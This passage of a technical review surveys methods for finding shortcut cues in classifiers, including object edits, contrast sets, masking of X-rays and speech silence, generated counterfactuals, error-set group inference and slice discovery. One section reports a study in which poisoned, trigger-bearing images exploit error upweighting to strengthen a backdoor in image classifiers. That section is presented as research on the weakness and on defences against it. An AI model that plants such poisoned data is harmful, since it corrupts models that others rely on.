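Targeted edits usually test a cue that someone already suspects, but *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) uses them to search for cues. Its method, SPIRE, needs a dataset in which annotators have outlined every object. The paper uses COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. For each pair of object types, SPIRE takes the images that contain both, covers one object with a grey box, and records how often the model changes its answer about the other.

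Covering the people in photographs of tennis rackets changed the model's answer about the racket 63% of the time. In unedited photographs, the model detected 86.6% of rackets when a person was present and 41.2% when nobody was. Neither result is conclusive by itself, since a grey box can disturb the model and rackets without players may be harder to recognise. But these weaknesses are different, so together the results are good evidence that the model relies on people to detect rackets.

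Plumb and colleagues screened about 2,700 pairs and found 29 with a flip rate of at least 40%. Some would have been hard to guess. The model was less likely to detect a tie when the picture contained a cat, and it used people to detect toothbrushes although the two were almost uncorrelated in the data. In a separate experiment with 13 pairs, the researchers made the correlation very strong, but for five pairs the model still lost little or no accuracy on balanced data. A list of correlations in the training set would therefore have included false alarms and missed real shortcuts.

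They also show one racket photograph whose gradient map suggests that the model doesn't rely on the player. The model failed to detect the racket when they removed the player, and still reported a racket when they removed only the racket. The edits exposed a shortcut that a viewer of the map could easily have missed, but one example can't show how often gradient maps hide shortcuts.

SPIRE can find an unsuspected cue only if annotators outlined it as an object, so it can't find blur, scanner noise or the position of a patient's shoulders. A person still has to judge whether a pattern is a shortcut, for example whether a dining table is fair evidence that a fork is present.

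### Edits written by people

Deleting words from a sentence often leaves nonsense, so language researchers have relied on people to write the edits. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), experts made small edits to test examples, usually changing the right answer. Unlike a cue edit, these edits change the valid evidence and leave incidental cues mostly as they were, so a model that relies on those cues will tend to repeat its old answer. A *contrast set* is the group of edited versions of one original example. A model's *consistency* is the share of contrast sets for which it gets every edited version and the original right.

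The researchers built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested strong models of the time. The last column below is the product of the two scores, which is the consistency to expect if errors on the original and edited versions were independent.

| Task (dataset) | Original test | Contrast set | Consistency | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 79.0 |
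| Stance towards a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 77.4 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| Sentence structure (UD English) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | 29.8 |

For the first three tasks, consistency is close to the product of the two scores, so it adds little information beyond them. For sentence structure it is much lower, so the parser tended to get one version right and the other wrong, as it would if it always gave the same answer. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the last two words belong to "ate", but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" they belong to "spaghetti". Gardner and colleagues conclude that the final noun almost never changed the parser's choice.

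To check whether the contrast sets were simply harder than the originals, the researchers answered examples from four of the datasets themselves, with nobody answering examples they had written. Their scores were only 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the contrast sets. Most examples took one to three minutes to write, so 1,000 would take 17 to 50 hours, but the sentence-structure examples took 15 minutes each. The researchers caution that contrast sets can reveal faults but can't prove that a model has none, because nobody can write every relevant edit.

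In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) collected similar edits on a larger scale and also used them for training. They paid crowd workers $0.65 per review to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without unnecessary changes, which took about five minutes each. A simple linear classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews scored 80.0% on original test reviews and 51.0% on revised ones, which is about chance. It had given weight to words such as "romantic" and "horror", which workers left alone because they express no opinion. The accuracy of BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%.

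Training on original and revised reviews together raised BERT's score on revised reviews to 95.1%. BERT also did better on other kinds of text than when it was trained on the same number of unedited reviews, scoring 85.1% instead of 80.0% on Amazon reviews and 82.9% instead of 79.3% on Twitter posts.

Later work on other tasks was less encouraging. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) studied natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. Models trained on 8,300 original and edited examples did no better on text from new sources than models trained on 8,300 unedited ones. They did worse when the researchers added "and false is not true" to the end of every test sentence, which adds a negation without changing the answer.

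*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains why this can happen. If no editor changes a valid feature, the model can't tell it from a spurious one. Suppose a premise describes two children eating pizza, and an editor makes the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears with both a true and a false label, so the model learns to ignore numbers. It will then do badly when someone changes "two" to "three".

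An analysis of a simple linear model found that training on edited data can give a larger error than training without it. This happens when the valid features have a total strength of 1 (measured by the squared length of their average signal) and the edits cover less than about 0.77 of it. Experiments showed the same problem. A model trained on examples edited by inserting words was 79.3% accurate on new insertions but 67.8% accurate on word replacements. A model trained on ordinary data was 75.2% accurate on the replacements.

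More varied edits may help. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, generated looser rewrites by machine, which in some settings were better training data for sentiment classification than human-written edits. Variety also matters in an auditor's tests, because a contrast set made with one kind of edit is weak evidence of how a model responds to other kinds.

### Removing the valid evidence

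In a masking test, the auditor removes the part of the input that should determine the answer and checks whether the model can still answer correctly. If it can, something else in the input predicts the label. The auditor can run this test without first naming that cue.

The conclusion from a masked-input test depends on how the model was trained. If the model was also trained on masked inputs, a good score shows that the dataset contains a shortcut, but not that a model trained on full inputs uses it. If the model was trained on full inputs, a good score shows that it can use the information that remains after masking.

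In *Mask of truth* (2024; journal version 2025), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues did both. They trained networks to recognise five conditions in 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest dataset. One network trained on full images, two on images with the lungs removed, and two on the lungs alone. In each pair, one network's images were cut along the lungs' outline and the other's were cut as a rectangle. The rectangles matter because removing the lungs along their outline leaves a black silhouette that still shows their size and shape.

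For effusion (fluid around the lungs), every network had an AUC between 0.85 and 0.93 when its training and test images were masked the same way. Even with the whole rectangle covering the lungs removed, the AUC for pneumonia was at least 0.74. The dataset therefore contains strong cues outside the lung area.

The network trained on full images also used information from outside the lungs. Its AUC for effusion was 0.86 on images with the lungs removed and 0.47 on images with only the lungs. The problem is somewhat smaller than this comparison suggests. Fluid collects around the lungs, so cutting along their outline may leave real evidence in the images without lungs and remove it from the images with only lungs. When the cut followed a rectangle around the lungs instead, the AUC on the lung images rose from 0.47 to 0.91. The network had also never trained on cut-out lungs, and might have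 done badly on them for that reason alone.

A radiology resident, serving as a human control, examined images without lungs that contained 35 cases of the five conditions and found two. One was an enlarged heart, which is still visible if only the lungs are missing. This suggests that the networks used something a doctor would not, but only one resident was tested, who also found some full images hard to judge without more information about the patient.

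Masking had detected a problem but had not identified the cue. Sourget and colleagues then used SHAP, the attribution method that had done well on planted hospital tags. On full images, it highlighted a pacemaker as evidence for an enlarged heart, a cue that an auditor can name and test. On images without lungs, it highlighted areas near the edge of the picture, where the researchers could see no reason for the model's answer.

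The same test gave a reassuring but possibly wrong result for eye photographs. The researchers trained networks to detect glaucoma in the Chákṣu dataset, which has 1,345 images. Doctors look for glaucoma in the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.68 on full images and 0.78 on the disc alone. Without the disc it was 0.58, or 0.44 when a whole rectangle was missing. These are roughly the results to expect from a model without a shortcut.

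However, the size of the disc is not in itself a sign of glaucoma, and a mask that removes or keeps the whole disc can't test whether the model relies on size. When the researchers enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images only, the AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because the enlargement also exposed a rim of tissue that was absent from the network's training images. Still, the result shows how a shortcut could lie inside the region that a masking test treats as valid, and an attribution map that highlighted the disc wouldn't reveal it either.

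### Silence in clinical speech recordings

Masking works for sound too. Earlier researchers had found that a classifier could detect Alzheimer's disease with almost 100% accuracy from the silent parts of recordings in the widely used Pitt corpus. Jouaiti and Ma looked for the same problem in five other clinical datasets in *All I Hear is Noise?* (2026).

They trained classifiers on features from wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech model. The features came from the full recordings, the first second, or the stretches that software had labelled as non-speech. The first second often contained no speech by the participant. They used different speakers for training and testing, and repeated each test after reducing the background noise. The scores below are weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and has a maximum of 1.

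| Dataset and task | Full recording | First second | Silence | Silence, noise reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, dysarthria (impaired speech) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ, depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| NeuroVoz, Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| UCLASS, recording site | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

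Everyone in UCLASS stutters, so the classifier for that dataset predicted the recording site. Its score of 0.89 shows that silence can reveal the site, but doesn't show that any diagnosis depends on silence.

The evidence for the other four datasets is uneven. In DAIC-WOZ, 66 of 275 participants were depressed. A rule that calls everyone healthy would score about 0.66, so the 0.74 for silence is only modestly better. TORGO has just 15 speakers, so a test set with a fifth of them has three people, and a different three might give a very different score. Such results can be unstable. On MDVR-KCL, which has 37 speakers, the score for silence with a different set of acoustic features was 0.52 before noise reduction and 0.87 after it.

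The "silent" portion may also have contained valid evidence. The software counted a stretch as speech only if its confidence was fairly high, so it may have classed faint or slurred speech as silence. Breathing could also carry real information about a disorder. The falls in TORGO and UCLASS after noise reduction are consistent with background noise being the cue, but noise reduction would weaken faint speech too.

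Jouaiti and Ma tried to identify the cue in TORGO with Shapley values, the attribution scores that SHAP is based on. The most important features concerned loudness, which depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. When they gave all recordings the same overall loudness and used the same features, the score for silence rose from 0.90 to 0.92. The attribution had suggested a plausible cue, but removing it did not make the dataset harder to classify. The original classifier may still have used loudness, with other cues available to take its place.

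### Images generated to flip a decision

A *generated counterfactual* reverses the usual order of an edit. Instead of choosing a feature and checking whether the answer changes, the auditor chooses a new answer y′ and lets software look for a small change that produces it. The software searches for an image x̃ that minimises

ℓ(f(x̃), y′) + λ d(x, x̃)

Here f(x̃) is the classifier's output for the new image. The term ℓ is large when that output is far from the target answer, d measures the new image's distance from the original image x, and λ sets the balance between the two. If the software can adjust pixels freely, it usually finds faint noise that changes the classifier's answer but means nothing to a viewer, so it needs a way to keep the image realistic.

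Most recent methods use a diffusion model, which has learned to produce realistic images by removing noise in small steps. A typical search adds enough noise to the original image to blur details but not the whole scene. It then removes the noise while the classifier's gradient pushes the image towards the target answer. Because the diffusion model favours realistic images, the gradient tends to produce visible changes, such as a different hair colour.

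*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer et al., 2025) describes several variants. DiME adds noise once and then updates the noisy version. ACE repeats the process from the latest image each time, filters the classifier's gradients through the diffusion model, and then restores as many of the original pixels as it can.

A person then compares the two images. Take a classifier that separates blond from non-blond people and has learned to associate blond hair with women. The software starts with an image of a blond woman and looks for one that the model classifies as "not blond". If it returns a woman with dark hair, the valid feature has changed, which Bender and colleagues call a true counterfactual. If it returns a blond man, the output has changed although the hair has not, and this false counterfactual reveals the shortcut.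 The auditor can use the share of true counterfactuals as a summary figure, and developers can retrain the classifier on the false ones with corrected labels.

This method lies between an explanation and a stress test. Like an attribution map, it starts from one decision, doesn't require anyone to suspect a cue beforehand, and leaves a person to interpret the result. Unlike a map, it also changes the input and shows how the output changes. It can expose cues that a map can't show well, such as size, colour or the absence of an object.

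An edited image that flips the model's answer proves only that this particular combination of changes was enough to flip it. It doesn't show how many ordinary decisions depend on the same cue, because the software searched for an image that would flip the answer. Once comparing the edited image with the original has suggested a cue, the auditor can make the same edit to a random sample of images and measure the flip rate against a control.

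### When an edit changes too much

The simplest problem is that edits can be unrealistic. Grey boxes are rare in photographs, so a model may respond to the box itself. Careful edits can leave traces too. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could tell revised reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. One check is to make the edit in two ways. Plumb and colleagues could cover an object with grey or have software fill in a plausible background. If both methods flip about the same share of answers, the effect probably doesn't come from the grey.

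Some features are hard to change separately. Surner and colleagues asked an image-editing model to change the gender of people in portraits while preserving their identity and hair colour. The edits often changed the hairstyle too and added artefacts, and the generated pictures looked different overall from real photographs. If a classifier's prediction flips after such an edit, any of these changes could be the cause. An auditor could estimate the effect of the processing by redrawing each portrait with the same software but leaving the gender unchanged, though this control would not separate the effect of gender from that of hairstyle.

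A generator can also inherit the correlation that the auditor wants to test. If nearly all the blond people in its training images were women, it may have trouble drawing a blond man. When asked to make a blond woman "not blond", it may then produce a dark-haired man, changing both the valid feature (hair) and the cue (gender). Bender and colleagues describe this swapping of one majority group for another as a failure of some earlier methods, and chose a generator designed to avoid it. Because the hair has changed, a reviewer would accept the swapped image as a true counterfactual even if the classifier had responded only to gender.

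## Can a model's errors reveal the groups it fails on?

To edit an input, a tester usually has to decide which feature to change. Collecting a model's errors requires no such decision, because the model's predictions can be checked against the labels in any labelled dataset. If a bird classifier relies on the background, its mistakes should include many waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, and a tester can collect them without labelling the backgrounds. Researchers developed most group-inference methods to repair models, so the evidence mainly concerns how well a second model performs after training on the inferred groups. An auditor instead wants to know whether a person could identify the cue from the errors.

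### Just Train Twice

The method that Liu and colleagues published in 2021 has four steps:

1. Train a first model in the ordinary way, but stop after T passes through the data (*epochs*), before it can memorise the exceptions.
2. Collect the error set E, which contains every training example that this model misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set in which each example from E appears λ times and every other example appears once.
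4. Train a second model on the new set.

The second model therefore minimises

J(θ) = λ Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) over E + Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) over all other examples

The method depends on a network learning easier features first. Backgrounds are easier to learn than birds, so a briefly trained network classifies waterbirds on water correctly but misclassifies waterbirds on land. The settings chosen for Waterbirds were T = 60 and λ = 100, so each misclassified image counted a hundred times.

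They also used three other datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model decides whether a person is blond, and the cue is gender, because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model decides how one sentence relates to another, and words such as "never" tend to accompany the label "contradiction". In CivilComments, the model detects toxic online comments, and the cue is the mention of a demographic group. These are the worst-group accuracies:

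| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO, which trains on group labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between standard training and Group DRO, but overall accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA.

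*Learning from Failure*, an earlier method from 2020, trains its two models side by side. The first, f_B, is deliberately biased. If p is the probability that it gives the correct label, its loss is (1 − p^q)/q instead of the usual −log p. The gradient of this loss is the usual gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.5, an example at p = 0.81 keeps 90% of its usual influence and one at p = 0.04 keeps only 20%, so the model concentrates on what it already finds easy. The second model, f_D, weights each example by

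W = log f_B / (log f_B + log f_D)

where f_B and f_D stand for the probabilities that the two models give the correct label. If the biased model gives a waterbird on land a probability of 0.05 and the second model gives it 0.5, the weight is 3.00/(3.00 + 0.69) = 0.81. For a waterbird on water, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.8, it is only 0.19.

### What an error set contains

Liu and colleagues checked their error sets against the true group labels, which they had not used to train either model. For the group on which standard training did worst, they measured recall (the share of the group that ended up in the error set) and precision (the share of the error set that came from the group):

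| Dataset | Group's share of the training data | Group's share of the error set (precision) | Share of the group in the error set (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

The worst group in Waterbirds is waterbirds on land, with 56 training images. A recall of 87.5% means that the error set contained 49 of them. If those 49 were 19.1% of the error set, it had about 257 images in total. Liu and colleagues also report how over-represented each group was, which is enough to reconstruct the rest:

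| Group | Training images | In the error set (approx.) | Share of the error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 19% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 | 26% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 53% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 2% |

More than half of the error set came from a majority group, in which the background points to the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images, so a briefly trained model labels too many birds as landbirds. These images helped the repair, since removing them from the error set lowered the second model's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Swapping every image in the error set for a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86%, which suggests that the repair depended on the mix of groups and hardly at all on which images represented them.

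A person looking for the cue in the error set will notice the background only by looking at each class separately. About 72% of the images are waterbirds, so when the classes are viewed together, the model just seems to be bad at waterbirds. Of the 72 or so landbirds in the error set, 68 (about 94%) are on water, compared with 5% of all landbirds in the training data. An auditor should therefore sort the errors by class and compare them with correctly classified images of the same class.

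On CivilComments, the first model's errors contained almost no information about the demographic cue, because the model had missed toxic comments in general. Toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, and this figure was almost the same for all eight demographic groups a comment might mention. Non-toxic comments were less than a tenth as common, again for every group. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels alone achieves about the same worst-group accuracy on this dataset as Group DRO.

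### The labels needed for tuning

Just Train Twice needs no group labels for the training data, but someone has to choose T, λ and the usual training settings. Liu and colleagues chose the values that gave the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which they could calculate only because that set had group labels. They then repeated the choice using average accuracy, which needs no group labels. The worst-group accuracies fell sharply:

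| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

When tuned on average accuracy, both methods did worse than standard training, which had scored 72.6% and 47.2%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the researchers had tuned standard training on the worst group. This probably also explains why their Waterbirds baseline is higher than the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported. Tuning on average accuracy tends to favour longer training and weaker regularisation, both of which let the first model memorise the minority images.

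The validation set can be small. Just Train Twice reached 86.9% with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation images (119), but dropped to 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, a twentieth (993 images) was enough. But the Waterbirds validation set was built with half of each class on each background. A random sample of 119 images with the training proportions would contain only one or two waterbirds on land, too few for tuning.

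This dependence matters more for an audit than for a repair. Someone who has background labels for a validation set already suspects the background, and can calculate worst-group accuracy without inferring any groups. In its original form, Just Train Twice therefore reduces the amount of labelling needed for a cue that somebody already suspects. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners must know about the spurious correlation to define the groups, and they leave open whether such methods can work without group labels.

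### When the errors vanish or mislead

A simple formula shows how the signal depends on the data. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, consider a first model that follows the cue except on a small share ε of examples. If the cue agrees with the label for a share ρ of the data, then the share of the errors that come from minority groups is

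(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ε = 0.02, the results are:

| Cue agrees with the label | Minority share of the data | Minority share of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 72% |
| 99% | 1% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first row corresponds to Waterbirds, where the actual share in Liu and colleagues' error set was about 46%, mainly because of the extra waterbirds on water. The table also shows that as the correlation gets stronger, a model's errors contain less evidence that it relies on the cue, even though it has more reason to do so. If every X-ray with pneumonia carries the hospital's marker and no other X-ray does, a model that uses only the marker makes no mistakes on that data. An attribution map or an edited image could still expose the model's reliance on the marker, because neither requires an example that breaks the pattern.

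Overfitting can also remove the errors that would reveal these groups. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, warn that inferring groups from a first model is sensitive to overfitting. If the model has memorised its minority images, as the one that sorted dark and bright squares had, the set of training errors is empty. Using errors on held-out data avoids this problem if those data contain enough minority examples.

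Wrong labels have the opposite effect and add irrelevant examples to the error set. In the simplified set of 1,000 bird images, 20 are in minority groups. If annotators mislabel a random 2% of the images, a model that uses only the background will disagree with the label on about 20 minority images and about 20 mislabelled majority images. About half of the error set would be annotation mistakes, and Just Train Twice would give those mistakes extra weight when training the second model.

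An attacker can exploit the same weakness. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) planted images with a trigger pattern and a wrong label, making up 1% of the training set. In a *backdoor* attack like this, the model is meant to work normally until the trigger appears. On Waterbirds, the error set of Just Train Twice contained 98.5% of the planted images and 94.6% of the waterbirds on land, but only 5.0% of the majority images.

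Upweighting the error set then strengthened the attack. The trigger caused errors on 20.4% of the Waterbirds test images, compared with 0.5% when the researchers removed the poisoned images from the error set by hand. On CelebA, the figures were 97.7% and 0.3%. A second method, which infers groups by clustering a network's internal features, had the same problem.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, no threshold on the loss can solve this. An attacker can flip the labels of images from the group that the first model classifies most confidently. If the model gives the true label an average probability of 0.99, it gives the flipped label 0.01, which is likely to be lower than the probability it gives the correct label in any genuine minority group. The poisoned images would then have a higher loss than the minority images, so raising the threshold would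 discard the minority images first.

Defences against poisoning make the reverse mistake, treating minority examples as poisoned. One defence that removes outliers during training also removed many blond men from a sample of CelebA. Worst-group accuracy was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers protected minority images from removal.

An auditor who inspects the error set without training on it avoids most of the danger. The error set may also help uncover the attack. One per cent of Waterbirds is about 48 images, and a trigger that recurs in 48 of a few hundred errors should be easier to notice than one that recurs in 48 of nearly 5,000 images.

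### Why errors alone cannot identify a shortcut

A first model's errors are the examples that break the rule it learned first. Even when the data are clean and contain plenty of these exceptions, the errors don't show whether the rule is valid or a shortcut. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that inputs and labels alone cannot determine which it is.

Their example has two features, each of which can be 0 or 1, and a label that can also be 0 or 1. In the pooled data, the first feature matches the label 75% of the time and the second 85%. Both match in 63.75% of cases, only the first in 11.25%, only the second in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. The data come from two sources of equal size, but nobody recorded which example came from which source. At least two histories could have produced these data:

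| Agreement with the label | Feature 1, source A | Feature 1, source B | Feature 2, source A | Feature 2, source B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 is valid | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Feature 2 is valid | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

Suppose data pooled from several sources could have arisen in two ways. In the first, the label depends on feature 1, and feature 2 is a spurious cue whose reliability varies between sources. In the second, the roles are reversed. Each combination of features and label has the same frequency in the pooled data in both cases, so an algorithm given only that data must give the same answer in both and will be wrong in one. If it were also given the source of each example, it could look for the feature whose agreement with the label stays constant across sources.

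Lin and colleagues generalize this into a theorem. If one process produces a dataset from a mixture of valid and spurious features, another process could have produced exactly the same distribution with a different set of valid features, including some that are spurious in the first process.

They also tested the problem on coloured handwritten digits. In one dataset, the digit's shape was valid and its colour was the shortcut. In the other, colour was valid and shape was the shortcut. In the test data, the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time:

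| Method | Knows the sources | Accuracy when shape is valid | Accuracy when colour is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL uses a biased first model to infer which source each example came from, and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every source. This worked well when the first model had learned a shortcut. But when it had learned mostly the valid feature, EIIL treated that feature as the shortcut and turned a fairly good classifier into a very bad one. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for the same kind of features but was given the true sources, did reasonably well on both datasets.

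Group inference can still be useful, but the theorem means that every such method relies on an extra assumption. Just Train Twice assumes that the network learns the shortcut before the valid evidence. That is plausible for backgrounds and hospital markers, but it would be false for a faint shortcut that competes with an obvious valid feature. Extra information can replace the assumption. Lin and colleagues use records such as when or where someone collected each example, and prove under what conditions these are sufficient. A person looking at the images also has extra information, because knowing what a bird is lets them tell which of two features is the background.

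### Do newer methods remove the need for group labels?

Methods from 2025 and 2026 have improved the error sets and, in some cases, dispensed with group labels altogether.

One improvement is to make the first model more biased. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) starts with image features from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. It removes the directions that correspond to the class names, here "waterbird" and "landbird", and trains the first classifier on what is left. With less direct information about the bird, the classifier relies more on the background.

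On Waterbirds, this raised precision for the worst group to 44.3%, compared with 24.1% for Just Train Twice on the same kind of features, with similar recall (80.4% and 78.6%). A person would look through about 100 images instead of about 180 to find roughly 45 waterbirds on land. The method requires a model that links images to text, and the class names must be ones the model recognizes.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) addresses the case of a fully trained model that makes no training errors. A network classifies most waterbirds on water by a general rule, but it has to memorise the waterbirds on land one by one, and Kumar expected memorised answers to be more fragile. Kumar blurred every training image and recorded whether the model's answer changed. On Waterbirds, the answer changed for about 70% of the images in each minority group, compared with 7.3% of landbirds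 on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water.

The procedure flagged 462 images, 169 of them from minority groups. Rebalancing the training data with these flags raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when rebalancing with the true groups. The procedure uses no group labels and does not require choosing a stopping point, but the evidence comes from one training run on one dataset, and Kumar did not test other blur strengths.

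Garg and colleagues also avoid group labels, including in validation. Their model is a tree that, after a first round of training, sends correctly classified examples of each class to an "easy" branch and misclassified ones to a "hard" branch. Each branch gets its own small classifier, and the process can repeat. They choose the tree's depth by treating the branches as groups and monitoring the accuracy of the worst one.

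The hard branches captured 74.4% of waterbirds on land and 82.2% of landbirds on water. The worst-group accuracies are comparable to those of methods that do use group labels:

| Method | Where it uses group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice (2021) | Tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| ExMap (2024) | Nowhere | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Kumar (2026) | Nowhere | 80.8% | Not tested |
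| Garg and colleagues (2026) | Nowhere | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| ProME (2026) | Tuning and fitting the last layer | 93.1% | 89.3% |

The figures come from different studies with different settings, so small differences between them mean little. ExMap, which Garg and colleagues include in their comparison, infers groups by clustering attribution maps. It uses the maps much as SpRAy does, but passes the clusters to a training algorithm instead of a person.

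The highest scores in the table still depend on group labels. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs no group labels for the training data, but it uses a group-labelled validation set to choose between models and to retrain the last layer, which is more than Just Train Twice required. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) weights each misclassified example by the model's uncertainty about it, and presents its method as needing no group labels.

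So a developer can now repair a model on these benchmarks without labelling any groups, and do about as well as Just Train Twice did. It is less certain that this would work for a shortcut nobody suspects. Researchers who work on Waterbirds know that the background is the shortcut, and this can influence how they design a method even if the method uses no group labels. Garg and colleagues warn that their method fails if the minority examples are easy to learn. A developer who applies the method to new data would also need group labels, or an external test, to find out whether the repair had worked.

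### From a set of errors to a named cue

To detect a shortcut from a set of misclassified images, a person has to see what the images have in common, which is hard when several kinds of failure are mixed together. *Slice discovery* software helps by sorting the images first. It searches for *slices*, sets of examples that share a recognisable attribute, such as "collapsed lung, no chest drain", on which the model does badly. It normally uses held-out data, so it can find failures even when the model has memorised its training set.

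Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a method with three steps:

1. *Embed.* A model such as CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, in a space that also contains text.
2. *Slice.* A clustering algorithm groups the images by these numbers, their labels and the audited model's predictions together. The images in a cluster therefore tend to look alike and to share the same kind of error.
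3. *Describe.* The software compares each cluster with phrases in the same space and produces a description in words.

The researchers tested Domino on 1,235 cases they built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a model that had a known weak slice. Domino found the weak slice in 36% of the cases, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and generated its exact name in 35%. An auditor who relied on Domino alone would miss most of these failures.

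Only some of the cases involved a shortcut. In others, the model did badly on a slice because the slice was rare in the training data, as night-time photographs might be, or because many of its labels were wrong. Poor performance on a slice is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut, but it does not show that there is one.

The automatic scores also don't measure how well people interpret the slices. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students who had some experience of machine learning. The researchers trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and did not plant any errors. They then produced 60 sets of images, with 20 from Domino, 20 from a similar tool called PlaneSpot, and 20 from a random sample of the model's errors.

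Each student saw the top 20 images from each of 12 sets, without knowing which method had produced them, and described in words a group on which the model did badly. This gave 180 hypotheses. To check them, the researchers searched for other photographs that fitted each description and ran the model on those. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on the described group was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the object class in general. For 136 hypotheses, they found enough matching photographs to decide:

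| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the student's description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Even people who looked at 20 random errors were right about a third of the time, which is encouraging. Domino roughly doubled that rate.

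Domino and PlaneSpot hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were no more likely to be correct (60%) than the two tools' hypotheses overall (61%). Johnson and colleagues think this follows from how the tools work. Suppose a model detects 380 of 400 trains in snow. A tool that looks for similar-looking errors may return the 20 misses as a slice. A viewer who sees only those images concludes that the model fails in snow, although it detects 95% of the trains there.

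The students often disagreed with one another as well. Three people saw each set, and all three described the same group for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices. For one slice, all three wrote that the model missed broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, they gave three different answers. Several viewers may therefore be better than one, as long as somebody tests each suggestion on new images.

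These students had a harder task than the participants in the blinded study of attribution maps, who only had to rate whether a model was fit for use, so the two studies don't show which kind of evidence helps people more. Even a correct hypothesis in the slice study doesn't identify a shortcut. If a model misses broccoli on pizza, it may have learned to rely on plates and other vegetables, or the broccoli may be small and half covered in cheese. An auditor could find out by editing the photographs, for example by replacing the pizza with a plate and leaving the broccoli unchanged.

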